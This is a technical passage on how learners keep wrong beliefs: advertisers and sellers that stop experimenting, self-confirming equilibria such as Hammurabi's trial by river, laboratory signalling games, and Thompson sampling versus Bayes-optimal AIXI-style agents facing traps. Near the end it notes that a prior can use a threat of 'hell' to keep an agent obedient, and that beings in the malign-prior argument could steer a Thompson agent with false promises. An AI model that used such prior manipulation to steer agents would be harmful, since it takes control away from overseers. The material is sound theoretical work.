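"Wrong" here means not exactly right. The firm's final belief about the return is a normal distribution with variance 1/V, and the theorem doesn't determine how large V becomes. If V stops at 100, a typical error is 0.1, which costs the firm 0.005 per period. If V stops at 4, a typical error is 0.5, which costs 0.125. A second theorem covers larger errors. If the prior is sufficiently concentrated near an incorrect equilibrium, such as the first row of the table, the firm's beliefs stay near it forever with probability as close to 1 as desired.

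Large errors also appeared when Kaji and colleagues simulated 2,000 advertisers whose shared prior was centred on the truth, a baseline and return of 10. Each advertiser faced different random shocks. After 5,000 periods, their estimates lay very close to the curve of equilibrium beliefs and had almost stopped moving. The baseline estimate was too high for 56 per cent of advertisers and too low for 44 per cent.

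The rule's responsiveness is what prevents learning here, so a rule of a different kind can succeed. Suppose a learner always chooses x to bring the predicted outcome to a fixed target. Revising the slope without changing the predicted outcome then leaves x where it is, and the shrinking mechanism disappears. Kaji and colleagues give a case in which such a learner, starting from a concentrated prior near the truth, learns both parameters with a probability close to 1. Its gaps also shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their squares add up to infinity. (Gaps of 1/√t have this property, for instance, and gaps of 1/t don't.)

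Many beliefs fit the advertiser's data equally well, and its prior and its luck determine which one it adopts. In other models, Bayes' rule favours some of the equally good explanations over others. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) considers a worker with an unsuccessful career who might have no ability, or might have some ability that bad circumstances cancel exactly. The second explanation needs two coincidences, one more than the first. As data accumulate, the worker's belief concentrates on the first, whatever smooth prior the worker began with. This doesn't happen for the advertiser, because all the pairs that predict the right sales at its chosen x need the same single coincidence.

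### Optimal experiments and infinite patience

The firm in the table ignores the value of information. That assumption may fit an automated bidding or pricing system, which maximises the objective its designers set for each period, but a firm that plans ahead would sometimes change x in order to learn. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, prove that such a firm also fails to learn the demand curve, for every discount factor below 1.

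The first proof does not carry over directly, because an optimal policy need not be smooth. It may jump between two equally good actions or choose between them at random. But when the belief is concentrated, changing x by a small amount d lowers the current payoff by an amount proportional to d², and the value of the information is also proportional to d². Kaji and colleagues use this to show that the optimal action stays close enough to a smooth rule for the gaps to shrink as before.

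A rough calculation indicates when deliberate experiments stop being worthwhile for the advertiser. With slope precision V, choosing x = b loses 1/(2V) per period on average compared with knowing the return. Moving x by d for one period loses d²/2 but raises V by about d², which reduces the loss in each later period by about d²/(2V²). Later periods together have γ/(1 − γ) times the weight of the present one, so the experiment is worthwhile only while V² is less than γ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, the limit on V is about 10, where the firm's uncertainty about the return still has a standard deviation of 0.32. For γ = 0.9999, the limit is about 100, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A more patient firm gathers more information, but it always stops experimenting at some point.

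The theorem also shows that, for a learner that discounts the future, no policy with a positive chance of learning the exact truth at regular parameters can be optimal. In the pricing example, where a seller with constant unit costs faces a linear demand curve, the parameters that aren't regular again have probability zero. One such case is when the best price exactly equals the unit cost.

Kaji and colleagues also simulated forward-looking sellers, using numerical approximations to the optimal policy with a discount factor of 0.6. True demand was 1 − x at price x, and production was free, so the best price was 0.50. Sellers who started with one concentrated prior had a median slope estimate of −1.57 after 1,000 periods, and those who started with another had a median of −0.66. A seller in equilibrium with the first estimate charges about 0.39 and earns 0.238 per period, and one with the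 second charges about 0.60 and earns 0.240. The best price earns 0.25. These mistakes cost only 4 or 5 per cent of profit, which is one reason why correcting them isn't worth much to a seller. In the advertising example, some firms that started with one of the priors got stuck near a wrong estimate, while others kept learning.

The result changes if the firm is infinitely patient and cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future. It could move x by 1 in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and otherwise follow its best estimate. After a million periods it would have run 1,000 experiments at a total cost of about 500, or 0.0005 per period. The average cost tends to zero while V grows without limit, so the firm learns the slope without lowering its long-run average profit. A firm with γ = 0.99 would have abandoned this schedule long before the millionth period, because by the hundredth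 experiment V is about 100 and the firm would be paying 0.5 for information worth about 0.005.

Kaji and colleagues prove that a policy achieves the best possible long-run average exactly when its total loss, compared with knowing the truth, grows more slowly than the number of periods. Much bandit research judges policies by this kind of standard. A policy that no discounting agent would choose can therefore meet it.

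### One fixed false belief

Overconfident people can also draw wrong conclusions from their own results. In a 2018 model by Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack, an agent is certain of a false value for its own ability and learns only about its circumstances. The equivalent in the advertising example is a firm that is certain of its baseline and learns only about the return.

Suppose the firm is certain that its baseline is 1.16, but the true baseline and the true return are both 1. At x = 1 it observes average sales of 2, credits 1.16 of this to its baseline, and concludes that advertising returns only 0.84. It cuts x to 0.84, observes average sales of 1.84, and now puts the return at 0.68/0.84, or 0.81. The firm started with the right level of advertising, but its estimate and its advertising both settle at 0.80, where it expects average sales of 1.8 and gets them.

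This is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, and the same pair of estimates is an equilibrium for Kaji and colleagues' advertiser. Their firm can also remain overconfident, but it gives some probability to every baseline and revises both estimates. The difference matters if both firms have to divide their time equally between x = 1 and x = 2, where average sales are 2 and 3. The firm that can revise its baseline learns that both the baseline and the return are 1. The dogmatic firm keeps its baseline at 1.16, and the return that best fits the data is then 0.90. More varied data improve its estimate of the return but can't correct it, because the firm gave the true baseline a probability of zero from the start.

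### Where the missing variation could come from

The theorems about regressions assume a stable world in which the learner's own choices produce all the data. Kaji and colleagues note that outside data, compulsory experiments, competitors' actions or natural variation could each change the conclusion. The advertiser would learn both its baseline and its return if a regulator made it alternate between two levels of effort forever. It would also learn them from a steady supply of results from other firms with the same baseline and return, as long as those firms chose different levels of effort.

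A seller can also create the variation itself. In the example with two demand curves, Harrison and colleagues show that a seller learns the true curve exponentially fast if it avoids every price at which the two curves predict nearly the same demand. They propose two modified versions of the policy that looks only one customer ahead. Under either version, the seller's total expected loss, compared with knowing the curve from the start, stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive. This result assumes that there are only two possible curves and that the seller doesn't discount the future.

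Customers can make it even harder for the seller to learn the demand curve. If they know the seller is learning, they may refuse a price they would otherwise accept, in order to get a lower one later. In *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, the seller often does best to post prices that reveal nothing useful about demand.

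## Superstitions that survive in games: the trial by river

A seller who is afraid to raise a price has a belief about how other people would respond. Game theorists study such beliefs when everyone is choosing and learning. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is the best response to what the other players would really do, even in situations that never arise. In the weaker *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player responds optimally to beliefs that are correct about what that player's own behaviour brings about (on-path) but may be false about what would happen otherwise (off-path). Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced the concept under this name in 1993, and Pierpaolo Battigalli had independently proposed it in 1987 as "conjectural equilibrium". The Berk-Nash equilibria in the advertising example belong to a later extension of the idea.

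*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives the example of a government that chooses between high and low inflation. Its payoff is 2 for low unemployment plus 1 for low inflation. The public's interests lead it to choose low unemployment whatever the government does, but the government believes that low inflation would bring high unemployment.

| Government's choice | Payoff the government expects | Payoff it would really get |
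|---|---|---|
| High inflation | 2 | 2 |
| Low inflation | 1 | 3 |

The government chooses high inflation, expects a payoff of 2 and gets it, so nothing contradicts its belief. This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because the government's best response to the public's real behaviour is low inflation.

The government also does the same thing in a Nash equilibrium where the public would respond to low inflation with high unemployment, although this would hurt the public too. The two equilibria produce the same observed behaviour and differ only in whether the government's fear is true. Fudenberg and Levine note that every self-confirming outcome of a two-player game is also a Nash equilibrium outcome, provided that everyone in the same role shares one belief and both players know the odds of any chance events. Without those conditions, a self-confirming equilibrium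 can produce behaviour that no Nash equilibrium would.

### Hammurabi's second law

The second law of Hammurabi, king of Babylon in the eighteenth century BC, dealt with unproven accusations of sorcery. The accused had to plunge into the river. If he drowned, the accuser took his house. If he survived, the accuser had to die and the accused took the accuser's house.

The trial by river seems to rest on the superstition that guilty people are more likely to drown than innocent ones. In *Superstition and Rational Learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) ask why a society that could sustain such a belief would use accusers, judges and a river when it could teach children that lightning strikes criminals dead. They answer that patient people would discover the truth about the lightning but might never discover it about the river.

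Their game has two players, a suspect and an accuser. The suspect moves first and either commits a crime or walks away, which gives both players 0. After a crime, the accuser names either the real criminal or an innocent third person. The accused goes into the river and drowns with probability p, guilty or not. If the accused survives, the accuser is executed instead. Drowning and execution each reduce the victim's payoff by P. The crime is worth B₁ to the suspect, and a false accusation is worth B₂ to the accuser.

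The game requires only that pP be greater than both B₁ and B₂. Suppose p = 0.5, P = 10, B₁ = 3 and B₂ = 2. A superstitious accuser knows how often guilty people drown but believes that innocent people never drown and that a liar therefore always suffers the punishment.

| After a crime, the accuser | Suspect's average payoff | Accuser's real average payoff | Payoff a superstitious accuser expects |
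|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 3 − 5 = −2 | −5 | −5 |
| Lies | 3 | 2 − 5 = −3 | 2 − 10 = −8 |

The accuser tells the truth because they expect a payoff of −5 from doing so and −8 from lying, although lying would actually yield −3. A suspect who expects a truthful accuser does better not to commit a crime. No crimes then occur, so no accusations test the superstition.

The *lightning game* has no accuser. Lightning strikes the suspect with the same small probability whether or not there has been a crime, but everyone believes that it strikes every criminal. Nobody commits a crime here either, so nobody sees evidence against the belief. Both games therefore have a self-confirming equilibrium without crime.

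### Why newcomers test the lightning

*Superstition and Rational Learning* examines which of these equilibria would last by placing the games in a population whose oldest members are continually replaced by newcomers. The newcomers start with the original prior, which may strongly favour the superstition but rules nothing out. Each suspect is randomly paired with an accuser in every period. People live for a fixed number of periods, learn only from their own games and maximise their discounted payoffs. A punished person loses P and plays again in the next period. Fudenberg and Levine suggest thinking of each "person" as a family or a gang, whose knowledge outlives its members.

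A state of this population is *patiently stable* if it is the limit of steady states as lives first become infinitely long and the discount factor γ then approaches 1.

Suppose that lightning practically never strikes anyone, but a newcomer is 95 per cent sure it strikes every criminal. The newcomer therefore expects a payoff of 0.95 × (−7) + 0.05 × 3 = −6.5 from one crime. But if no lightning comes, the newcomer can gain 3 from a crime in every later period. With γ = 0.99, the later periods together count for 99 times as much as the present one, so the expected future gain is 0.05 × 3 × 99 = 14.85. This outweighs the expected loss, so the newcomer commits the crime, survives and keeps committing crimes. With γ = 0.9, the expected future gain is only 1.35, so the newcomer never commits a crime and never learns that lightning rarely strikes criminals.

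For a young accuser who is just as patient and just as sure of the river superstition, lying yields 3 less than telling the truth if the superstition is true and 2 more if it is false, for an expected loss of 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 2 = 2.75. The accuser can use anything learned from the lie only after another crime. If the accuser is needed in any given period with probability c, even a lie that revealed the whole truth would be worth at most 0.05 × 2 × 99c, or 9.9c. An accuser who expects to be needed in fewer than about 28 per cent of periods should therefore never try a lie.

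The suspects' own experiments keep c low. Young suspects commit a few crimes, truthful accusers send them into the river, and they learn correctly that they lose 2 on average from crime, so they stop. When people live longer, they spend a smaller share of their lives on such experiments, so crimes become rarer and accusers have less reason to experiment.

The order of the two limits matters. For any fixed γ, however close to 1, long enough lives make crimes so rare that accusers don't lie. If outside causes kept the crime rate fixed, sufficiently patient accusers would try lying and learn that it benefits them. Suspects would then have nothing to fear, and the deterrent would fail.

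### One step and two steps off the path

A point in a game is *one step off the path* if a single departure from actual play leads straight to it. In the lightning game, the false belief is about what happens after a crime, which is one step off the path. In the river game, a crime leads to the accuser's choice, and the false belief is about what would happen if the accuser then lied, which is two steps off the path. Patient people try the moves available to them in situations they often meet, so they learn what happens one step off the path. They seldom meet the situations where they could learn about the second step.

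Fudenberg and Levine formalize this idea. A *subgame* is the rest of a game from some point onwards. A *subgame-confirmed equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in which play is also self-confirming in every subgame that begins one step off the path. The better-known *subgame-perfect* equilibrium is stricter, since it requires a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, however far off the path.

Their main theorem covers games in which players see all earlier moves and nobody moves twice. In these games, under some conditions on ties and randomisation, every subgame-confirmed equilibrium produces the same observed play as some patiently stable state. They also prove a partial converse for all games in their model, which is that a patiently stable state must be a Nash equilibrium in which nobody makes a plainly inferior final move.

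The crime-free river equilibrium passes the theorem's test. The lightning equilibrium fails the converse, because committing a crime is the best response to how lightning really behaves. A third version of the game shows why the river is needed. A truthful accusation always leads to the criminal's punishment in this version, and the accuser risks nothing. The accuser can then see from the payoffs alone, without experimenting, that lying gains 2. Accusers lie, and committing a crime becomes worthwhile. The river makes the result of a lie uncertain, so accusers can hold a superstition about it. An earlier version of the paper, *Steady State Learning and the Code of Hammurabi* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2004), concludes that "Hammurabi had it exactly right", because the law uses as much superstition as patient rational learning allows.

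The same thing can happen without any chance events. Three players move in turn, and each can stop the game or pass. Whoever stops it gets 1 and the others get 0, but if all three pass, each gets 2. Player 3 would pass, but player 2 wrongly believes that player 3 would stop, and so would stop first. Player 1 occasionally passes as an experiment, correctly learns that player 2 stops, and so otherwise stops immediately. Player 2 gets so few turns that testing player 3 isn't worthwhile. All three would be better off passing, but the false belief that prevents this is about a move that is reached only if players 1 and 2 both pass.

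### How far this explains Babylon

The theorem shows that the river superstition can last, but not that it must. Fudenberg and Levine's proof uses priors that strongly favour the superstition and under which people learn about lying only by lying themselves. A state in which suspects commit crimes and accusers lie is also patiently stable. The model also leaves out gossip, because each person learns only from their own cases. If successful liars told their friends, there would be far more evidence against the superstition.

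One objection is that people who drown can't learn anything. Fudenberg and Levine reply that the people with the relevant evidence are false accusers who went unpunished, and they are still alive. Their model explains why there would be too few of them to upset the norm.

Accusers who can create their own opportunities are a bigger problem. A man who murders his wife and blames a stranger decides when to test the river. Fudenberg and Levine exclude such cases and have in mind a witness who happens to see a murder in the town square. They add that a person who keeps claiming to have witnessed crimes soon loses credibility, which makes it less useful to know that lying works. But they have little information about how common either kind of crime was in Babylon, and describe their game as only loosely motivated by the code.

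### Senders who never learn what receivers would do

*Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment* (Fudenberg and Vespa, 2019) provides laboratory evidence that people do get stuck in this way. Students played 120 rounds of a game, each with a randomly chosen partner. One partner, the sender, had a colour, red or blue, and chose In or Out. If the sender chose In, the receiver chose a square or a triangle, which determined both payoffs. The receiver didn't know the sender's colour, and neither partner knew the other's payoffs. Students were paid for one randomly selected round. The sender's payoffs, in dollars, were as follows.

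| Sender's colour | Out | In, and the receiver chooses square | In, and the receiver chooses triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 15 | 20 | 16 |
| Blue | 15 | 18 | 5 |

A red sender should always choose In. Square is the best choice for receivers if more than a third of the senders who choose In are red, so receivers should learn to choose it. In is then better than Out for blue senders too. But a blue sender who fears the triangle and stays Out never sees what receivers choose.

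Fudenberg and Vespa changed only how senders got their colours. In one version each sender kept the same colour throughout, and in the other the computer drew a new colour every round. A sender whose colour changes will often be red, choose In and see how the receiver responds, and can use that information when next blue. In both versions the only Nash equilibrium is for all senders to choose In, but learning theory predicts that some permanently blue senders will stay Out.

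In the last 20 rounds, receivers chose square more than 95 per cent of the time, so choosing In was worth about $17.35 on average to a blue sender, against $15 for staying Out. Yet 49 per cent of the 45 permanently blue senders stayed Out throughout those rounds, compared with 33 per cent of the 45 senders whose colours changed, who stayed Out whenever they were blue. After adding two more sessions with changing colours, Fudenberg and Vespa estimate the difference at 18 percentage points.

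From round 61 on, players could lock in their choice for the rest of the session. The permanently blue senders who locked in Out had seen a median of 1.5 receiver choices, compared with 51 for those who locked in In. Fudenberg and Vespa didn't ask players what they believed, but a sender who cares only about the average payoff should stay Out only if they think the chance of a square is below 77 per cent, and the true chance was at least 18 points higher.

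Missing evidence doesn't explain everyone who stayed Out. Senders with changing colours who locked in Out when blue had seen a median of 35 receiver choices, and showing such senders what they could have expected to earn from In didn't change their behaviour. They may have disliked the risk of getting only $5, though this is more plausible for the early rounds than the late ones. In an earlier experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, 68 per cent of participants were cautious enough to prefer Out at 80 per cent squares, which is close to the early rate, but only 17 per cent were cautious enough at the late rate of 95 per cent. Some senders may therefore have made up their minds too early. The self-confirming belief is the best explanation for the 18-point gap between the two versions, but not for the whole 49 per cent.

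Earlier bargaining experiments suggest that such ignorance can be expensive. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player, the responder, refuses. Proposers usually offer close to half and never learn which smaller offers responders would have accepted. Fudenberg and Levine report that proposers lost three to five times as much money through this ignorance as responders gave up by knowingly refusing offers.

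### Hopeful and fearful mistakes in policy

Governments can make the opposite mistake and try a bad policy because they wrongly think it is good. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical relationship estimated under one policy may break down when the policy changes. In Fudenberg and Levine's illustration, a peasant can eat seed corn worth 1 unit or plant it and grow 4 units. A dictator takes 1 unit in peacetime and all 4 in wartime, and war is as likely as peace. Planting leaves the peasant 1.5 units on average, so the peasant plants and the dictator collects an average of 2.5. An econometrician notices that high taxes bring in 4 units and low taxes only 1, and recommends high taxes all the time. The peasant then eats the seed, and revenue falls to zero.

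That mistake produces the evidence that corrects it. The government that fears low inflation gets no such evidence, because it is mistaken about a policy it never tries. Fudenberg and Levine compare the two kinds of error in a simple bandit problem. The existing policy is worth 0 in each period, and a new one succeeds (+1) or fails (−1) with unknown probability. The last two columns of the table show the share of time the government spends on the better policy, with later periods discounted.

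| Expected average payoff of the new policy | True average payoff | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | −0.2 | 10% | 39% |
| −0.2 | +0.2 | 0% | 51% |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 6% | 48% |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 0% | 0% |

The hopeful government always learns eventually, but it suffers failures along the way. The fearful government either never tries the new policy or, if it is patient enough, tries it and may settle on it. With γ = 0.9 and mild errors, the fearful government does better than the hopeful one, because the policy it has to try in order to learn is also the better one.

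A little evidence can even strengthen a false fear. Fudenberg and Levine imagine an agency that sets rules for two countries seeking the same foreign investor. Investment in a country creates total benefits of 3 per unit if the country grants the investor a monopoly, and 4 if it doesn't. In one year out of ten, exactly one country refuses to grant a monopoly, and the investor puts everything into the other. The agency's records therefore show benefits of 0 without a monopoly and an average of 3.3 with one. Although the agency has seen many refusals, it has never seen both countries refuse in the same year. If they did, the investor would still invest in both, and each would get 4.

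It is less clear how often real policies get stuck like this. The inflation example simplifies a model by Thomas Sargent, Noah Williams and Tao Zha, who argue that a self-confirming equilibrium can't adequately explain why American inflation accelerated in the 1970s or why it fell in the 1980s. Their explanation is that the government's mistaken beliefs gradually changed as data came in.

### Players who doubt their own models

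The players discussed so far trust their beliefs, even false ones. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) studies players who suspect that none of the models they can think of is right. Such a player evaluates an action under several models that fit the feedback so far, and also considers how badly the action might do if the truth lay somewhat outside them, giving less weight to possibilities further from the models. In equilibrium, each player chooses the best action by this cautious standard, and the resulting feedback can't refute the player's models.

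This kind of doubt can destabilize a Nash equilibrium even if the players' models are correct. Suppose one action pays 1 for certain and another pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. A player who trusts those odds is indifferent and may choose at random, as many Nash equilibria require, but a player who suspects the odds are slightly worse strictly prefers the certain 1. Formenti shows that Nash equilibria with random choices need not be self-confirming for such players, although in the classical theory they always are.

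More informative feedback reduces the set of equilibria. But Formenti finds no general rule that greater doubt makes untried actions less attractive and so allows more equilibria in which nobody tries them. The effect of doubt becomes predictable if players observe their own payoffs and consider only departures from their models that are consistent with what they have observed.

### One player against nature

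We can describe the dogmatic agent as the only player in a game against nature, where nature's strategy is the true environment. The agent's policy is the best response to its beliefs, and its predictions converge to the truth along the path it takes, so in the limit it is in a self-confirming equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium of the same game, the agent's policy would have to be optimal in the true environment. If the prescribed policy earns 0.3 and the best alternative would earn 1, the agent can remain in a self-confirming equilibrium worth 0.3 even though the only Nash equilibrium is worth 1.

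*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) discusses this for groups of universal agents, using Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's *subjective Nash equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, each agent responds optimally to its own model of the world and correctly predicts the probabilities of what happens in actual play. Kalai and Lehrer proved that Bayesian agents approach such an equilibrium in repeated games if their priors give positive weight to how the others really play. When the agents know their own payoffs and see every move, some Nash equilibrium always produces the same behaviour as the subjective one.

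That equivalence fails in general reinforcement learning, where agents also have to learn what their rewards would be. Meulemans and colleagues give the dogmatic agent's belief as an example. In this setting, they prove convergence only to subjective equilibria, even for the agent they propose, which predicts its own actions as well as the world's. Even where the equivalence holds, it doesn't rule out bad outcomes. High inflation in the first example is also a Nash outcome, but the government would be better off without it.

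A player who faces other people can sometimes correct a false fear by reasoning about their payoffs. If the government knew the public's payoffs, it could work out that the public would respond to low inflation by choosing low unemployment, without trying low inflation first. A dogmatic agent facing nature can't reason this way because nature has no payoffs.

The fear of hell closely resembles the lightning superstition because it concerns the result of a single departure from the usual behaviour, one step off the path. Patient newcomers would refute such a belief in the lightning game, because that game starts afresh in every period. Even a newcomer who is sure that lightning strikes criminals expects to lose 10 once and then carry on. The dogmatic agent expects to lose everything from then on, including the future in which it could use what it learned. With hell at a probability of 10/11,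 disobeying is worth at most 0.09 to the agent, however patient it is.

Replacing the agent with a series of newcomers would not help if each had the same prior and cared only about its own life, since each would make the same choice. A family that shared its knowledge could choose differently. Suppose that hell would trap only the member who disobeyed, that later members would see what happened, and that disobeying is worth 1 if there is no hell. The first member to disobey gives up 0.3 for a gamble worth 0.09, a loss of 0.21. Each later member has a 1 in 11 chance of gaining 0.7, which is worth 0.064. The test is worthwhile if the family gives all later members together more than about 3.3 times the weight of the first, which it does if it weights each lifetime at more than 0.77 times the one before.

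## Thompson sampling: acting on one hypothesis at a time

The dogmatic agent weighs all its hypotheses together before each action, so one hypothesis that predicts a severe enough punishment determines every choice. In *Thompson sampling*, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its posterior weight, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Eventually it draws one under which the feared action is the best choice, and tries it. This overcomes the dogmatism, but it can lead the agent to take actions that it has good reason to think are dangerous.

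### The algorithm

William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for what are now called bandit problems. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, extended it to any countable class of environments, including those with traps. Their agent repeats three steps:

1. Draw one environment from the current posterior.
2. Follow the policy that would be optimal in that environment for one effective horizon.
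3. Update the posterior on everything observed in the meantime.

The horizon leaves out a fraction ε of the discount weight, and ε shrinks towards zero as the agent ages. With γ = 0.99, the agent follows each draw for 299 steps when ε = 0.05 and 459 steps when ε = 0.01.

The agent in the original two-door example gave the pit a probability of 0.7 and never opened the right door. A Thompson agent with the same beliefs has a 30 per cent chance on each draw of picking a world without a pit, and if it does, it opens the right door. The first reward there rules out the pit. The agent has a 97 per cent chance of opening the door within ten draws. If the pit were real, it would be just as likely to open the door, and would fall in.

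Following each sampled hypothesis for a whole horizon lets the agent complete long experiments. Suppose that a hypothesis of weight 0.1 predicts treasure at the end of a corridor 20 steps long, and that turning back is best under all the others. An agent that follows each sample for the whole horizon needs to draw the treasure hypothesis only once to reach the end, while an agent that samples again at every step would have to draw it 20 times in a row, which has a chance of 1 in 10²⁰.

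### Why the agent's value converges

Leike and colleagues proved that this agent is *asymptotically optimal in mean*. In every environment with positive prior weight, the expected gap between the best value still attainable and the value the agent gets tends to zero. Equivalently, the probability that the gap exceeds any fixed positive amount tends to zero. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and they think a rate is probably impossible for such large classes.

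Leike gives an intuitive argument for the case where the world is deterministic. Some hypotheses lead to policies that are nearly optimal in the true world, so drawing one of them does no harm. If a hypothesis predicts more reward than the true world can deliver, the agent earns less than predicted when it acts on it, which is evidence against the hypothesis. A hypothesis that predicts too little reward may not be contradicted when the agent follows its policy, because that policy may earn exactly the predicted amount. But the true hypothesis keeps a positive weight, so the agent keeps drawing it and then earns more than the pessimistic hypothesis allowed.

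Chance complicates this, because a bad result may be bad luck. The full proof uses the fact that the agent's hypotheses eventually make the same predictions about the consequences of its actual behaviour. A Thompson agent's behaviour is random and includes the optimal policy for every hypothesis that keeps some weight.

Suppose the truth and a rival hypothesis each keep a weight of at least 0.1. The agent then has at least a 1 per cent chance of drawing the rival twice in a row, and so of following the rival's policy for a full horizon from any point between the draws. If the two hypotheses' predictions about the results of the rival's policy differed by more than 0.01, their predictions about the agent's actual behaviour would differ by more than 0.0001. Eventually the predictions about actual behaviour differ by less than that, so the predictions about the rival's policy must be within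 0.01 of each other. The same argument applies to the truth's policy.

The rival's policy is optimal under the rival hypothesis. In the true world, it is therefore at most 0.02 worse than the best policy, not counting rewards beyond the horizon. The agent may never find out which hypothesis is true, but the policies of the hypotheses it still draws perform well.

A Bayes-optimal agent gets less from the same on-policy guarantee, because it follows only one policy.

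### Breaking the dogmatic prior

Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, the odds stay at 100 to 1 in favor of hell as long as the agent obeys the prescribed policy π. A Bayes-optimal agent may therefore obey forever.

If we treat the ordinary mixture as a single hypothesis, a Thompson agent samples it about once in 101 draws. The agent then acts like an ordinary AIXI for one horizon, and normally departs from π at some point. A single reward above 0 after that departure refutes the threat of hell. The chance of sampling the ordinary mixture at least once is 63 per cent in 101 draws and 99 per cent in 500.

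This can take a long time. At 299 steps per draw, 101 draws take about 30,000 steps. With ε = 0.000001, the agent would need a million draws on average. For any positive ε, the agent will eventually disobey, but someone who chooses the prior can make the delay as long as they like.

Leike and colleagues describe a related way for the prior to keep its influence. If the class contains its own Bayesian mixture, as AIXI's class does, the prior can give that mixture a weight close to 1. The mixture makes the same predictions as the agent as a whole, so its weight never changes. The Thompson agent then draws the mixture nearly every time and behaves almost exactly like a Bayes-optimal agent, but it is still asymptotically optimal.

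### Acting on a false promise

A *promising hypothesis* fits the evidence so far and predicts great reward from an action the agent has not tried. Suppose one has a weight of 0.01 and nothing the agent sees in the meantime refutes it. The chance that the agent picks it at least once in 100 draws is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. When it does, the agent acts on the hypothesis for a whole horizon, despite having been 99 per cent sure that it was false.

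The arithmetic is almost the same as for the cure, because the Thompson agent tries an action for the same reason whether its fear of that action is probably unfounded or probably justified.

In the next table, the left door is worth 0.8 and the right door gives a reward of 1 every day if there is no pit.

| Probability of a pit | Bayes-optimal agent | Thompson agent opens the right door on the first draw | Within 100 draws |
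|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Opens the right door at once | 90% | Almost certainly |
| 0.70 | Never opens it | 30% | Almost certainly |
| 0.99 | Never opens it | 1% | 63% |
| 0.9999 | Never opens it | 0.01% | 1% |

By the rule for risky tests, the Bayes-optimal agent opens the right door only if the probability of a pit is below 20 per cent, or below 0.2 per cent if the pit is as bad as −100. The Thompson agent would be equally likely to open it in either case, because when it draws a world without a pit, it ignores how bad the pit would be. It also ignores how well it is already doing, so it would be just as likely to open the right door if the left one were worth 0.99.

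If the Thompson agent assigns probability 0.99 to a pit behind the right door and gets no other evidence, it is certain to open that door eventually, so by its own beliefs it has a 99 per cent chance of ending up in a pit. Discounting means that this barely lowers the policy's expected value. With γ = 0.99 and a new draw every 299 steps, the policy is worth 0.79 under the agent's own beliefs, compared with 0.80 for staying at the left door forever, because the first draw will probably keep the agent at the left door and only 5 per cent of the discount weight is left by the second.

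The fall isn't a failure under asymptotic optimality either, because every action inside the pit is equally good and the agent is doing as well as it still can. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this and add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains treasure. Cohen, Catt and Hutter later proved a general theorem based on this observation.

False threats do less damage to a Thompson agent than false promises do. If a hypothesis of weight 0.01 predicts hell for anything except standing still, the agent stands still for about one horizon in a hundred. The rest of the time it moves around and refutes the threat. Threats are more dangerous than promises to a Bayes-optimal agent, since a promise of small weight hardly changes its estimates. The intelligent beings in the malign prior argument could therefore steer a Thompson agent by making promises and waiting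 for it to draw their hypothesis.

### Regret and recovery

The *regret* of a policy over m steps is how much less total undiscounted reward it is expected to earn than the best policy for the true environment. An agent learns well by this standard if its regret is *sublinear*, meaning its average regret per step tends to zero. No agent can guarantee sublinear regret in every environment. In Hutter's HeavenHell example, any fixed first choice has zero regret in one world and a regret of m in the other.

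Leike and colleagues therefore assume that the environment is *recoverable*. This means that if an agent follows the worst possible policy up to time t and then switches to the optimal one, the value it loses compared with following the optimal policy from the start tends to zero as t grows. They prove that any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean, including Thompson sampling, has sublinear regret in such an environment. The result also requires that the discount weights are positive and never increase, and that the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

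The assumption can fail even when every accident is temporary. Suppose that the worst accident leaves the agent without reward for ten days, and that the agent can get a reward of 1 on all other days. With γ = 0.99, such an accident removes 9.6 per cent of the agent's value whether it happens on day 10 or day 10 million. The loss doesn't tend to zero, so this world isn't recoverable for that agent. It would be recoverable if the agent's horizon grew with age, because ten lost days would then matter less and less. If day t has weight e^(−√t)/√t, for example, the horizon for ε = 0.05 is about 600 days at day 10,000 and about 6,000 at day one million.

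Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the true environment can have linear regret. With γ = 0.5, it prefers a reward of 1 today and nothing afterwards to a reward of 0.4 every day, because their discounted values are 0.5 and 0.4.

Sublinear regret doesn't imply asymptotic optimality. Suppose a bandit has one arm that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0, and the agent pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After a million steps it has lost only 20 rewards, but its value is at least 1 − γ below the optimal value each time it is about to pull the bad arm.

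### Mistakes that never stop

Convergence in mean also allows a Thompson agent to keep making mistakes forever, as long as they become rarer. Leike and colleagues give an example in which the agent gets a reward of ½ per step by staying where it is. Its hypotheses include worlds where, from some future step k, two exploratory moves in a row lead to a reward of 1. In the true world, such moves never earn that reward. The agent can rule out the values of k it has already tested, but later values always remain, so it never stops exploring.

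After the first exploratory move, turning back is best, but the agent has committed to the hypothesis it drew and makes the second move too. With γ = 0.9, turning back is worth 0.45 and going on is worth at most 0.405. This loss of at least 0.045 occurs infinitely often with probability 1, so the gap does not converge to zero. Leike and colleagues expect that drawing a new hypothesis at every step could fix this, under strong assumptions about discounting.

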